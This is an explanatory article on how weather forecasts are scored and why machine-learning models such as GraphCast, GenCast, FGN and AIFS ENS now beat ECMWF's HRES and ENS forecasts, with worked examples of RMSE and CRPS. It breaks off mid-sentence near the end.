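# Why ECMWF forecasts are no longer a clear gold standard for evaluating machine-learning weather models

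## How weather forecasts are made, scored and compared

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) is an intergovernmental organisation that forecasts the weather of the whole globe, mainly for the next two weeks. It issued its first operational forecasts in 1979. It has traditionally used a physics-based model, a program that steps the equations of the atmosphere forward in time. Since about 2022, this model has faced competition from learned models, whose rules for turning today's weather into tomorrow's come from machine learning on decades of past data. Researchers who build learned models have mostly judged them against two ECMWF forecasts, a single run called HRES and an ensemble of many runs called ENS. For several years, beating these two was accepted as proof that a model was good. Many learned models now win, so it has become less clear what a win proves. That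 depends on how forecasters produce a forecast, what they check it against and which score they use.

### From observations to an analysis

A global forecast starts from the temperature, wind, humidity and pressure at every point of a grid that covers the Earth at many heights. No set of instruments measures all of these values. Modigliani, Sandu and colleagues report in *From space to forecast* that ECMWF receives around 800 million observations a day, of which about 60 million pass quality control and become available to the forecasting system. Most come from about 90 satellite instruments, and the rest come from weather stations, balloons, aircraft, ships and buoys. The coverage is uneven, and satellites detect radiation, from which scientists have to infer temperature and humidity.

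Forecasters fill the gaps in the observations with a short forecast started from their previous estimate of the atmosphere, then adjust that forecast towards the new observations. This procedure, called data assimilation, produces an analysis, which is a gridded best estimate of the atmosphere at one time. According to ECMWF's *Fact sheet* on the subject, the centre has used a method called 4D-Var since 1997. The method repeatedly alters the starting conditions of the short forecast until it closely matches the observations at the times and places they were taken, while still obeying the physical laws in the model.

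The arithmetic is easiest to see for one thermometer. In ECMWF's *IFS Documentation* (2026) the analysis is the sum of the background (the short forecast) and an increment. For a single temperature at a single grid point, the general formula reduces to

increment = B / (B + R) × (observation − background),

where B is the error variance of the background and R that of the observation. Suppose the background is 20 °C, the thermometer reads 22 °C, and the thermometer's error variance is three times the background's. The weight is then one quarter and the analysis is 20.5 °C. The real calculation handles millions of observations together, and it spreads each correction to neighbouring places and related variables. Where good observations are plentiful, the analysis follows them. Where they are scarce, it is mostly model.

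ECMWF upgrades its system once or twice a year, so its archived analyses do not form a consistent series. A reanalysis provides one by rerunning past decades through a single fixed assimilation system. The best-known reanalysis is ERA5, and most learned models train on it. According to *WeatherBench 2* (Rasp, Hoyer and colleagues, 2023), the paper behind the field's main benchmark, ERA5 uses the version of ECMWF's model that was operational in 2016, on a 0.25° grid (roughly 30 km), with hourly data back to 1940. Its successor, ERA6, is in production.

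### HRES and ENS

ECMWF's physics-based model is the Integrated Forecasting System, or IFS. Some of its equations relate pressure, density, temperature and height. Others describe how fast wind, surface pressure, temperature and water vapour change. The program computes the change over a short interval, updates every grid point and repeats. Many processes, such as convection, turbulence and the growth of cloud droplets, are too small for the grid. ECMWF's *Model structure* page describes the formulas, called parameterisations, that represent their average effect within each grid cell. The model needs a lot of computing power. Rasp and colleagues report that one 15-day run at 9 km takes about 52 minutes on 64 computing nodes with 128 processor cores each.

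HRES is one such run. It starts from the unperturbed analysis, has a grid spacing of about 9 km and extends to ten days. (It was a separate product until May 2026, when ECMWF (2026) removed the duplication between it and one run of the ensemble.)

A single forecast run doesn't show how reliable it is. The atmosphere is chaotic, so the small errors that the analysis always contains can grow into a completely different weather map. ENS therefore consists of one unperturbed control run and 50 perturbed runs, all to 15 days. The perturbations come from three sources. ECMWF runs several data assimilations in parallel with slightly altered inputs and uses the differences between the resulting analyses. It adds singular vectors, which are patterns of initial error that grow especially fast. It also varies the model physics at random during the run.

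If 35 of an ensemble's 50 members show rain, the forecast probability of rain is 70%. Such a forecast is reliable, or calibrated, if it rains in 70% of the cases where the ensemble gives that probability. It is sharp if the members lie close together. According to ECMWF's *Fact sheet* on ensembles, a forecast should be both reliable and sharp, since a very wide ensemble can be reliable but of little use.

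The difference between HRES and ENS has changed over time. *ECMWF Ensemble Forecasts* (Lang, 2019) lists ENS with a grid of about 18 km and 91 vertical levels, although it started from an analysis with a 9 km grid and 137 levels. ENS moved to 9 km in June 2023, and ECMWF's *Medium Range Ensemble* page now lists 9 km and 137 levels for every member. A test that compares a learned model with ENS on weather from 2018 or 2020 therefore uses the coarser ensemble.

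Averaged over many forecasts, each perturbed member is less accurate than the control, because the perturbation moves its starting state away from the best estimate. The members are useful as a group, and researchers also often average them into an "ensemble mean", which is too smooth to be a possible state of the atmosphere but does very well on some scores.

### How a learned model makes a forecast

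A learned model starts from an analysis too. *AIFS-CRPS* (Lang, Alexe and colleagues, 2024) describes an ensemble version of AIFS, ECMWF's own learned system. The model takes the state of the atmosphere six hours ago and now, and predicts the state six hours from now. Each prediction is then fed back in with the state before it, and forty such steps make a ten-day forecast. A neural network with 229 million adjustable numbers computes each step without using equations of motion.

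Training sets those numbers. The computer takes a past date from ERA5 (here 1979 to 2017), produces a forecast, measures its error against the ERA5 state that followed, and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce it. Lang and colleagues did this 300,000 times for a single six-hour step. They then trained on sequences that grew to twelve steps, or 72 hours, because a small error in one step becomes part of the input to the next. Finally, they fine-tuned on ECMWF's operational analyses from 2016 to 2023. The finer of their two models has 542,080 grid points per level, compared with about 6.6 million for the IFS at 9 km.

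Pangu-Weather, from the Chinese company Huawei, consists of four networks with steps of 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours, so a 31-hour forecast takes one step of 24 hours, one of 6 and one of 1. GraphCast, from Google DeepMind, uses only six-hour steps. According to Google Research's *FAQ* for WeatherBench 2, training GraphCast took around four weeks on 32 specialised chips, but the trained model produces a ten-day forecast in under a minute on one of them. Because each forecast takes so little computing, large ensembles are practical. To produce an ensemble, the AIFS design of Lang and colleagues feeds new random numbers into the network for every member at every step. The members start from the same perturbed initial conditions as ENS.

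The learned model therefore replaces only the step that turns the analysis into a forecast. The observations, the assimilation and the perturbed starting states can all still come from ECMWF. A learned model that beats HRES from the same analysis is better at forecasting from that analysis, but the result is not evidence of a better way to produce the analysis itself.

### Scores for a single forecast

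Researchers score a forecast by comparing it with verification data, usually an analysis or reanalysis for the moment the forecast describes. They score each target separately, where a target is a combination of variable, height and lead time (the time from the start of the forecast to that moment).

The usual score for a single forecast is the root mean squared error, or RMSE:

RMSE = √(average of (forecast − truth)²).

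The average covers all grid points and all forecasts in the test. Each grid cell is weighted by its area because cells on a latitude–longitude grid shrink towards the poles. RMSE has the same unit as the variable, and lower is better. Squaring gives large errors more weight. For example, errors of 1, 1, 1 and 5 °C have a mean of 2 °C but an RMSE of about 2.6 °C.

Weather centres report the anomaly correlation coefficient alongside RMSE. To calculate it, they subtract the climatology, the long-term average for that place, date and hour, from both the forecast and the truth. This leaves two maps of anomalies, such as "4 °C warmer than usual", and the score is the correlation between them. A perfect forecast scores 1 and the climatology scores 0. ECMWF considers a forecast's placing of large weather systems no longer useful when the score is below 0.6. The two scores are sensitive to different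 errors, so a forecast with every anomaly in the right place but at half its true size would have a perfect anomaly correlation but a poor RMSE.

Comparison with a baseline usually takes the form of a skill score:

skill = 1 − (score of the new forecast / score of the baseline).

This works for any score where lower is better. If the new forecast has an RMSE of 1.8 °C and the baseline 2.0 °C, the skill is 0.10, or a 10% improvement. A skill of zero means the two score the same, and a negative skill means the new forecast is worse. Skill also depends heavily on the choice of baseline. Against climatology with an RMSE of 4.0 °C, the same forecast has a skill of 0.55. ECMWF needs a fixed baseline to track its own progress. Haiden and Chevallier's *Forecast performance 2025* therefore uses a forecast from the ERA5 system, with a bell curve of uncertainty added around it, as the baseline for ENS.

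### Scores for an ensemble

An ensemble offers a distribution, so it needs a score for distributions. The standard one is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS:

CRPS = E|X − y| − ½E|X − X′|.

Here y is the outcome, X and X′ are two independent draws from the forecast distribution, and E means the average over such draws. The first term is the average distance between a member and the outcome. On its own, it would favour an ensemble with every member at the same central value. The second term, half the average distance between two members, offsets this by lowering the score as spread increases. The CRPS is a proper score, meaning that its expected value is lowest when the forecast distribution matches the true one. For a single forecast, the second term is zero and the CRPS equals the absolute error.

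Suppose three members forecast 18, 20 and 22 °C and the outcome is 21 °C. Their distances from the outcome are 3, 1 and 1, which average 5/3, or 1.67. The second term is half the average distance between members over all nine ordered pairs, including each member paired with itself. Three pairs have a distance of 0, four a distance of 2 and two a distance of 4, for a total of 16. The average is 16/9, and half of that is 0.89. The CRPS is 1.67 − 0.89 = 0.78 °C.

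The plain form includes each member's zero distance from itself, and these three zeros make the forecast distribution look narrower than it is. The corrected form, which meteorologists call "fair" or "adjusted", leaves them out. The total of 16 then covers six pairs, half the average is 1.33, and the CRPS is 1.67 − 1.33 = 0.33 °C. The score is less than half what it was, although the forecast and the outcome are the same. Roberts (2026), in *Ensemble-size-dependence of deep-learning post-processing methods*, points out that the plain form is biased for finite ensembles and favours overconfident ones.

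The gap between the plain and fair forms shrinks as members are added. In a perfectly calibrated ensemble the outcome behaves like one more draw, so E|X − y| equals E|X − X′|, and the plain form is too high by a fraction 1/N for N members, or a third for three members and 2% for fifty. Even 2% can matter when models are only a few per cent apart, and papers do not all use the same form, so their CRPS values can be compared only after checking which one each uses. Rasp and colleagues use the fair form. *GenCast* (2023), Google DeepMind's paper on a learned ensemble, uses the plain form on the grounds that its members reuse a limited set of ECMWF starting states, which the fair form would wrongly treat as unlimited.

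The fair CRPS also has weaknesses. If the members are 21, 21 and 35 °C and the outcome is 21 °C, it gives a perfect score of zero, and would do so whatever the third member's value. Lang and colleagues therefore trained their model on a blend of 95% fair and 5% plain CRPS. The fair CRPS also assumes that the members are independent. Roberts studied post-processing methods (statistical corrections of a model's raw output) in which each member's correction depends on the other members, and found that the fair CRPS could improve while the ensemble became too wide.

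A second check, the spread–skill ratio, measures calibration directly. It divides the ensemble's spread, the typical standard deviation of its members around their mean, by the RMSE of that mean. A calibrated ensemble has a ratio of 1, and a lower value means that the spread is too small for the error. Small ensembles need another correction, for which Roberts uses a factor of √((N + 1)/(N − 1)), where N is the number of members. This is 1.41 for three members and 1.02 for fifty. A ratio of 1 is necessary for reliability but not sufficient, because an ensemble that is too wide in some weather situations and too narrow in others can still average out at 1.

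### Why ECMWF became the reference

The simplest reason ECMWF forecasts became the gold standard is that they were good. *Evaluation of ECMWF forecasts* (Haiden, Janousek and colleagues, 2025) finds that the centre still leads other weather centres overall in medium-range forecasts of the upper air, meaning the large-scale flow well above the ground. An upgrade in November 2024 widened that lead. For surface variables, however, other centres have partly moved ahead, especially at short range and most clearly for precipitation.

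ECMWF's lead was also easy to verify. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) has set procedures for computing and exchanging standard scores, and ECMWF notes on its forecast-quality pages that these let anyone compare centres within one framework. ECMWF also publishes scorecards that show whether a new version of its model does better or worse than the last on each of dozens of targets. Developers of machine-learning models therefore already had a set of tests to use.

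ECMWF archives its global analyses for 00, 06, 12 and 18 UTC together with the forecasts that started from them, so a research group can obtain a full year of HRES forecasts without running the IFS. Its ERA5 reanalysis is public. ECMWF can therefore supply a machine-learning model's training data and starting conditions, the forecasts it is compared with, and the data used to score both. This is convenient, but it also means that a comparison can depend on ECMWF's own modelling in several places.

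### WeatherBench 2

In 2023, researchers at Google and ECMWF turned these habits into a shared test by releasing WeatherBench 2, which provides open data, evaluation code and a website with current scores. It specifies what to score, and entrants choose everything else, including input data and resolution, so it compares whole forecasting systems and not just network designs. Its baselines are HRES, ENS, the ENS mean and climatology. It also includes ten-day forecasts made with the 2016 IFS version and started from ERA5, which are the closest physics-based counterpart to a learned model that starts from ERA5.

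The main test year is 2020, with forecasts started at 00 and 12 UTC every day, 732 in total. Rasp and colleagues repeated the scoring for 2018 and found only small changes in how the models compare. They consider one year enough for most of their scores but too short to evaluate forecasts of hurricanes or heat waves.

Before scoring, the code averages every forecast onto a 1.5° grid, which is about 170 km at the equator and is the standard for WMO comparisons. Each cell covers 225 cells of the 0.1° HRES grid. The averaging keeps coarse models from being penalized for their resolution, and Rasp and colleagues report that relative differences between models stay consistent at other resolutions. But a 9 km model gets no credit for detail that the averaging removes. Machine-learning models trained on ERA5 are scored against ERA5, while the IFS forecasts are scored against the starting states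 of ECMWF's operational forecasts, because the two datasets differ even at hour zero.

The headline results cover eight variables. The table gives heights as pressure levels, where 850 hPa is about 1.5 km up, 700 hPa about 3 km and 500 hPa about 5.5 km.

| Headline variable | What it mainly reflects | Single-forecast score | Ensemble score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geopotential at 500 hPa (roughly, the height of that pressure level) | Large-scale flow | RMSE | CRPS |
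| Temperature at 850 hPa | Large-scale flow outside the tropics | RMSE | CRPS |
| Specific humidity at 700 hPa | Moisture transport and, indirectly, cloud | RMSE | CRPS |
| Wind at 850 hPa | Flow in the lower atmosphere | RMSE | CRPS |
| Temperature at 2 m | Weather at the ground | RMSE | CRPS |
| Wind speed at 10 m | Weather at the ground | RMSE | CRPS |
| Mean sea level pressure | Strength of cyclones | RMSE | CRPS |
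| Precipitation over 24 hours | Weather at the ground | SEEPS | CRPS |

SEEPS (stable equitable error in probability space) sorts precipitation into dry, light and heavy and penalises forecasts for predicting the wrong class. Rasp and colleagues call the precipitation evaluation a placeholder because ERA5 does not use data from rain gauges or rain radar, and its rainfall comes largely from its forecast model.

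WeatherBench 2 argues that "no single metric or set of metrics" can fully describe a good forecast, and it asks readers not to treat the benchmark as a contest with one leaderboard. Its rainfall results support this. HRES ranks first on SEEPS, ahead of smoother forecasts such as the ENS mean, but the order reverses on RMSE. The ensemble scores, CRPS and the spread–skill ratio, treat each variable at each place separately, so neither measures whether a member's wind and pressure fit together into a plausible storm.

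On the scorecards of Google Research's *WeatherBench 2* website, the colour of each cell shows a model's percentage difference from ECMWF's HRES forecast in RMSE, or from its ENS forecast in CRPS. ECMWF's forecasts for 2020 are therefore the baseline for every other model.

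## How learned models overtook both ECMWF forecasts

At the beginning of 2022, HRES was still much more accurate than every learned model. FourCastNet was one of the first learned models to work on a 0.25° grid, and its five-day forecasts of geopotential at 500 hPa had errors about 40% larger than ECMWF's. A survey had concluded that machine learning needed "a number of fundamental breakthroughs" before it could beat conventional forecasts, as Bi, Xie and colleagues note in *Accurate medium-range global weather forecasting with 3D neural networks* (2023). Two learned models outperformed HRES before the end of 2022, and a third outperformed ENS in December 2023.

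### Pangu-Weather and GraphCast against HRES

Pangu-Weather came first, in a preprint of November 2022. Bi and colleagues tested it on the weather of 2018, at lead times of up to seven days. They report a lower RMSE and a higher anomaly correlation than ECMWF's operational forecast for every variable they tested, five in the upper air at 13 heights and four at the surface. The RMSE was typically about 10% lower. For geopotential at 500 hPa after five days, it was 296.7 m²/s² against 333.7, equivalent to an error of about 30 m instead of 34 m in the height of that pressure level. A Pangu-Weather forecast was usually as accurate as an ECMWF forecast with a lead time 10 to 15 hours shorter, and for specific humidity the difference was more than 24 hours.

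Bi and colleagues used ERA5 both to start Pangu-Weather and to score the forecasts, which favours a model trained on ERA5. In their test on 88 tropical cyclones, Pangu-Weather's mean position error after three days was 120 km, against 162 km for HRES. They acknowledge that this comparison is "somewhat unfair" because HRES started from operational data and Pangu-Weather from ERA5.

*GraphCast* (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022) followed a month later with a more careful test. It scored each model against its own kind of analysis: GraphCast against ERA5, and HRES against HRES-fc0, the states from which later HRES forecasts started. The test covered the same number of variable and height combinations, 69, at 20 lead times up to ten days, for a total of 1,380 targets. GraphCast had the lower RMSE on 90.3% of them. For geopotential at 500 hPa, its RMSE was 7% to 14% lower.

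Most of the targets on which HRES did better were in the stratosphere. GraphCast was significantly better on 96.9% of the remaining targets when the 50 hPa level was excluded, and on 99.7% when the 100 hPa level was excluded too. GraphCast's training gave errors at these high levels the least weight, so its weaker results there probably reflect the developers' priorities as much as the limits of the method.

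GraphCast also beat Pangu-Weather on 99.2% of the 252 targets for which Lam and colleagues could compare the two. Both models had beaten HRES, so a win over HRES was already not enough to distinguish the best learned models from each other, and such wins soon became routine. *ArchesWeatherGen*, a paper on a later model designed to need little computing, cites seven earlier works for the statement that models trained on ERA5 can outperform HRES on a wide range of scores.

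### What training on squared error produces

GraphCast's training minimises the squared difference between its forecasts and ERA5. It începe with forecasts of one six-hour step and ends with twelve-step forecasts, averaging the error over all the steps. Pangu-Weather's four networks each learn only a single step, and their training minimises the absolute error instead.

The starting state never fully determines what follows, because the analysis contains errors and leaves out detail. Suppose that, after many nearly identical starting states, the pressure at some point was 990 hPa half the time, with a storm overhead, and 1010 hPa the other half, without one. The network has to give one number, and 1000 hPa has the lowest average squared error, even though that pressure never occurs in this example. This number is the conditional mean, the average of all possible outcomes given the starting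 state.

On a map, the same effect smooths away fronts and storms whose position is uncertain, increasingly so at longer lead times. Pangu-Weather was trained to minimise absolute error, which favours the median of the possible outcomes instead of the mean, but Bi and colleagues found that its maps were also smoother than ECMWF's. Lam and colleagues found that training on longer chains improved GraphCast's scores at long lead times but also made its forecasts blurrier. When they fitted the most favourable blurring filter to each model, GraphCast still won on 88.0% of targets, so smoothing does not explain most of its wins.

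A network of this kind contains no randomness, so it gives the same forecast every time it starts from the same state. Ensembles made by starting it from many slightly different states perform poorly. Bi and colleagues made 100 forecasts with Pangu-Weather from randomly altered starting states and found too little spread. *GenCast* reports a similar experiment with GraphCast, which beat ENS on only 27% of targets, mainly at short lead times, even with extra perturbations. The members differ too little because each one lies near the middle of the possible outcomes. In the example above, they would cluster around 1000 hPa when they should split between 990 and 1010.

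### Diffusion and GenCast

GenCast produces a random draw from the possible outcomes, whereas GraphCast produces their average. *Probabilistic weather forecasting with machine learning* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2024) describes how GenCast uses diffusion, the technique behind many image generators, in which a network is trained to remove noise. During training, random noise of a randomly chosen strength is added to the real change in the weather over 12 hours. The network receives this noisy change and the two preceding weather states, and has to recover the original change.

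To make a forecast, the program runs this in reverse:

1. It fills the globe with pure random noise, as a first candidate for the change over the next 12 hours.
2. The network estimates the clean change from the candidate and the two latest weather states.
3. The program moves the candidate part of the way towards that estimate, to a slightly lower level of noise.
4. It repeats this until no noise is left. There are 20 such steps, which need 39 runs of the network.
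5. It adds the finished change to the current state and starts again for the next 12 hours. Thirty rounds make a 15-day forecast.

The network still learns from squared error, so each of its estimates is an average, but only over outcomes compatible with the candidate it receives. At first the candidate is nearly all noise, so the average covers almost every possible outcome. As the noise falls, the candidate takes on a definite pattern, with the storm either present or absent, and outcomes that don't match it drop out of the average. The result is one sharp weather map. Starting from new noise gives a different map, and if training has worked, each kind of outcome appears about as often as it would in reality.

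Price and colleagues compared 50 GenCast members with the 50 perturbed members of ENS on 2019 weather. GenCast had a significantly lower CRPS on 97.2% of 1,320 targets (97.4% in the preprint), and on 99.6% of those with a lead time above 36 hours. The largest gains, between 10% and 30%, were mostly at lead times up to three to five days, for surface variables, temperature and humidity. GenCast's spread was also close to its error, so its lower CRPS did not come from overconfidence.

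The CRPS scores each place separately, so Price and colleagues added tests that also depend on how accurately each ensemble member predicts several places at once. In an idealised calculation of the total output of neighbouring wind farms, GenCast's CRPS was about 20% better than ENS's for the first two days. For tropical cyclones, GenCast's average track one to four days ahead was about as accurate as ENS's at a lead time 12 hours shorter.

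Price and colleagues point out that the 1,320 targets are not independent. A model that places a low-pressure system correctly will tend to win on pressure, wind and temperature together, at several heights and lead times. The test also leaves out the stratosphere, where GraphCast had lost to HRES, because the public ENS archive has all 50 members at only eight pressure levels, all in the troposphere.

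As a control, Price and colleagues also trained a second model with GenCast's network design on squared error for a single 12-hour step, and made an ensemble by perturbing its starting states. This ensemble matched or beat ENS on 82% of targets, far more than GraphCast did, but it was consistently overconfident and GenCast beat it on 99% of targets. The gap was wider when they scored the highest value within each of many regions, which depends on sharp local features. The control matched or beat ENS on 50% of these targets, while GenCast beat ENS on 97.6%. A good network trained on squared error for one short step thus accounts for a large part of the wins over ENS, and diffusion adds realistic spread and detail.

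### Training on the CRPS

Diffusion is slow compared with other learned methods. At 39 network runs for every 12 hours of forecast, one 15-day ensemble member takes 1,170 runs, or about eight minutes on one of Google's chips. Several groups therefore train models directly on the CRPS, and these models need only one run per forecast step.

The network receives a weather state and a set of random numbers. During training, the program runs it twice from the same state with different random numbers and so obtains two forecasts, x₁ and x₂, for each variable at each place. With y as the outcome in the analysis, the fair CRPS of this two-member ensemble is

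loss = ½ (|x₁ − y| + |x₂ − y| − |x₁ − x₂|).

If the outcome lies between the two forecasts, the loss is zero. If both forecasts lie on the same side of the outcome, the loss is the distance from the outcome to the nearer one. A network that ignores the random numbers produces two identical forecasts, so its loss is always the full error. A network that scatters its forecasts too widely will often put both far from the outcome on the same side. Over many cases, the loss is lowest when the forecasts vary exactly as much as the real outcomes do, so the network learns how uncertain the weather is from only one outcome for each date.

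ECMWF's AIFS ENS and Google DeepMind's FGN (functional generative networks), which Google later released as WeatherNext 2, both work this way. AIFS ENS draws separate random numbers for every point of an internal grid, while FGN uses 32 random numbers for the whole globe at each step.

That small number helps with a weakness of the method, which is that the CRPS scores each place separately, so a network could score well even if the weather in different parts of a member didn't fit together. In FGN the same 32 numbers influence about 87 million output values, so the network cannot easily change the weather in one place without changing it elsewhere. Alet, Price and colleagues (2025), in *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*, think this is probably why FGN's members are coherent, but they don't claim that it guarantees coherence. The coherence itself is well supported,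 as FGN beat GenCast in 99.9% of cases when they scored averages over regions between 120 and 3,828 km across.

FGN also consists of four separately trained networks, each supplying 14 of the 56 members. The random numbers represent uncertainty about the weather, and differences between the networks represent uncertainty about the model. Generating a 15-day member takes just under a minute, about an eighth of the time GenCast takes, even though FGN is larger and uses six-hour steps.

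Alet and colleagues tested FGN on 2023, using HRES-fc0 as both the starting state and the truth. FGN beat ENS on 99.3% of targets, by an average of 10.8% and at most 27.7%. A version of GenCast adapted to operational data beat ENS on 96.5% of targets that year, but by an average of only 4.7%. The two models' shares of targets won are close because GenCast's was already near 100%, but FGN's average lead over ENS is more than twice as large.

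ENS moved to a finer grid on 27 June 2023, during the test year. FGN's average lead over ENS fell from 12.0% before the upgrade to 9.7% after it, and GenCast's fell from 5.6% to 3.7%. The two periods cover different seasons, so the upgrade may not account for the whole change. FGN still beat the finer ENS on 99.2% of targets.

To examine where FGN's advantage over GenCast comes from, Alet and colleagues built a reduced version with one network of GenCast's size and 12-hour steps, without training it on chains of forecasts. Its CRPS was on average 2.7% better than GenCast's. Training on chains of up to eight steps raised the improvement to 4%, and the full FGN, with larger networks, shorter steps and a four-network ensemble, reached 6.5%. The change of training method alone therefore accounted for less than half of the gain.

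### ECMWF's scorecard for AIFS ENS

The most informative comparison comes from ECMWF, which has run AIFS ENS operationally alongside ENS since 1 July 2025. Lang and colleagues tested the research version of AIFS ENS against ENS at its full 9 km resolution. Both ensembles had 50 members and started from the same perturbed states. Differences in score therefore come from the forecast step, and an old version or a coarse grid did not put ENS at a disadvantage.

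Lang and Magnusson (2025), in *AIFS ENS becomes operational*, scored the operational model's forecasts against ECMWF's analyses and against observations from weather balloons and surface stations. Their scorecard covers forecasts started twice a day from 1 March 2024 to 1 March 2025, at lead times from one to 15 days, for the northern and southern extratropics and the tropics.

| Part of the forecast | AIFS ENS compared with ENS |
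|---|---|
| Upper air in general | Better, by up to 25% |
| Upper air at the shortest lead times | Can look worse against analyses, but not against observations |
| Temperature at 100 hPa | Worse against analyses, and less clearly so against balloons |
| Temperature at 2 m, against stations | Better at all lead times |
| Rain and snow over 24 hours, against stations | Better in the first half of the 15 days only |
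| Wind speed at 10 m, against stations | Worse |

The model probably forecasts less well at 100 hPa, about 16 km up, because of how it was trained. Lang and colleagues weighted errors in proportion to pressure, so an error at 100 hPa counted a tenth as much as one at 1000 hPa. They also trained a coarser version in which no level had a weight below 0.2, and it did better than the finer one at these heights. This result resembles GraphCast's in the stratosphere and suggests that a different weighting would close at least some of the gap.

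The research version forecast precipitation better than ENS for about the first eight days. Lang and colleagues attribute its later losses to an ensemble spread that is too narrow for precipitation. For several upper-air variables, the spread of AIFS ENS is too wide, probably because it uses starting perturbations that ECMWF chose for ENS, which has larger errors. Perturbations chosen for AIFS ENS could therefore improve its scores further. Lang and Magnusson also list artefacts, such as traces of rain in deserts.

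ECMWF's annual verification is more favourable to the learned system than this scorecard. Haiden and Chevallier report that AIFS Single and AIFS ENS typically reduce errors by 5–15% in the medium range, and by about 10% for precipitation, equivalent to half a day to a day of lead time. ECMWF's Technical Advisory Committee, whose assessment they reproduce, also found AIFS ahead for 10 m wind, especially over Europe and more so over flat terrain. This finding and the scorecard's may both be right, although they appear to conflict, because the committee judged AIFS as a whole and emphasised Europe, while the scorecard covers AIFS ENS over much larger regions.

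The next table collects the headline results. The percentages come from different years, scores and sets of targets, so they can't be used to rank the learned models against each other.

| Model | Training | ECMWF forecast and test period | Targets won | Size of the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu-Weather | Absolute error | Operational single forecast, 2018 | All tested variables | Typically 10% (RMSE) |
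| GraphCast | Squared error | HRES, 2018 | 90.3% of 1,380 | 7–14% for 500 hPa geopotential (RMSE) |
| GenCast | Diffusion | ENS, 2019 | 97.2% of 1,320 | 10–30% where largest (CRPS) |
| GenCast, operational version | Diffusion | ENS, 2023 | 96.5% | 4.7% on average (CRPS) |
| FGN | CRPS | ENS, 2023 | 99.3% | 10.8% on average (CRPS) |
| AIFS ENS | CRPS | ENS, March 2024 to March 2025 | No overall count | Up to 25% for the upper air |

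### Where the lead comes from

A model trained on ERA5 can beat the IFS, even though an old version of the IFS produced ERA5, because it learns to predict a later analysis from an earlier one, and observations have corrected the later one. It does not learn to imitate IFS forecasts. If the IFS tends to make the air over some region too warm, a ten-day IFS forecast can drift in that direction, whereas each assimilation brings the ERA5 series back towards the observations. The same drift in the network's predictions would count as an error during training, so the network learns to avoid it. Physics-based models have no comparable automatic correction. Lam and colleagues note that the accuracy of these models does not improve just because more past data become available, and that specialists have to improve the equations and approximations by hand.

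If this were the whole explanation, the lead would consist mainly of a smaller bias, or average error. The square of the RMSE is the sum of the squared bias and the squared random error:

RMSE² = bias² + random error².

If a forecast has an RMSE of 2 °C and a bias of 0.5 °C, removing the bias entirely would lower the RMSE to 1.94 °C, an improvement of only 3%. For a 10% improvement, the bias would have to be almost 0.9 °C. Bias alone therefore can't easily explain why learned models lead by 10% or more on many upper-air targets, unless the physics-based model has a large bias. Lang and Magnusson report that AIFS ENS has both a smaller bias and a smaller random error than ENS.

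Lang and colleagues separated the two effects for forecasts of up to 46 days. They ran a coarse version of their model from 260 starting dates between 2018 and 2022 and compared its weekly averages with those of ECMWF's physics-based system. In the raw output, the learned model was better for a range of variables, particularly in the tropics. They then expressed each forecast as a departure from its own model's usual state, which removed most of the bias and a large part of the learned model's advantage. The learned model was still considerably better for the first two to three weeks, but after that the two systems were about equal. Correcting systematic error therefore accounts for a major part of the lead over several weeks. The experiment does not show how much it contributes in a five-day forecast, where biases have had less time to build up.

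This also matters for whether the headline results are fair, because weather services usually correct such biases before issuing a forecast. Price and colleagues compared the raw outputs of GenCast and ENS, as is standard practice. They note that post-processing can improve both, but do not determine which would improve more.

There are several proposed explanations for the part of the lead that comes from smaller random errors. One is that the network learns relationships that are hard to write as equations. Bi and colleagues argue this from their results for specific humidity, where their gain over ECMWF was largest. Humidity depends heavily on clouds and convection, which physics-based models can only approximate. Another explanation is that errors accumulate less, because Pangu-Weather covers a week in only seven 24-hour steps, and models trained on chains of forecasts learn to handle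 their own earlier errors. Neither explanation has a test as direct as the one for bias.

Learned models did not overtake the ECMWF forecasts by resolving finer detail. The coarse version of Lang and colleagues' model has 40,320 grid points per level, spaced about 110 km apart, while ENS has about 6.6 million. The coarse version still beat ENS on most upper-air variables, partly because the standard 1.5° scoring grid hides ENS's finer detail. At surface stations, where local detail matters more, the coarse version lost to ENS on precipitation, and the version with a 30 km grid did much better.

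### What learned models still take from ECMWF

Pangu-Weather, GraphCast, GenCast, FGN and AIFS ENS replace only the forecast step and leave data assimilation to ECMWF. All five were trained on ERA5, and FGN, AIFS ENS and the operational version of GenCast were trained further on ECMWF's operational analyses. This further training prepares a model for the data it will receive in daily use, because ERA5 is not available in time to start a real forecast. The 2018 and 2019 tests of Pangu-Weather, GraphCast and GenCast still started from ERA5. FGN's test started from HRES-fc0, and AIFS ENS starts every day from the perturbed states that ECMWF prepares for ENS.

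Several groups, including one at ECMWF, are trying to train and start models directly from observations. When Lang and colleagues published their model in December 2024, these systems did not yet outperform physics-based data assimilation. The models that beat ENS therefore still depend on the IFS for the analyses they train on and start from.

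## Why a single forecast run scores worse than an average

Pangu-Weather and GraphCast beat HRES on RMSE, often by about 10%. But an HRES forecast is one physically possible course of the weather, with storms and fronts at full strength, while a GraphCast forecast is close to the conditional mean, the average of the possible outcomes. An average tends to have a lower RMSE even when it contains no more information about the coming weather, so beating HRES on RMSE is weak evidence that a model is better.

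### A 50% chance of rain

Suppose a weather situation brings 10 mm of rain half the time and none the other half, and nothing in the observations shows which will happen. A perfect physics-based model then forecasts either 0 or 10 mm and is right half the time. When it is wrong, the squared error is 100, so its mean squared error is 50. A model that always forecasts 5 mm, an amount that never falls, has a squared error of 25 every time. Its RMSE is therefore 5.0 mm, 29% lower than the physics-based model's 7.1 mm.

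The same holds for any set of possible outcomes. If their mean is m and their variance is v, a fixed forecast f has an expected squared error of

v + (f − m)²,

which is lowest when f equals m. A forecast that is itself a random draw from the possible outcomes has an expected squared error of

v + v = 2v,

because the forecast and the outcome each vary independently around m. The average therefore halves the squared error and divides the RMSE by √2. Brenowitz, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Probabilistic Benchmark for AI Weather Models*, trace this result to a 1974 paper by Leith and complain of "substantial confusion in the literature" about it.

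The full penalty does not apply to HRES at every lead time. HRES starts from the best estimate of the atmosphere rather than a random one, so its forecast stays near the middle of the possible outcomes while errors are small. The penalty grows as the possible outcomes spread out.

A forecaster can also lower the RMSE without computing an average, by shrinking every departure from the climatology. Subich, Husain and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*, give the formula. If real departures have a standard deviation of 1, and the forecast ones have a standard deviation of s and a correlation of r with the real ones, then

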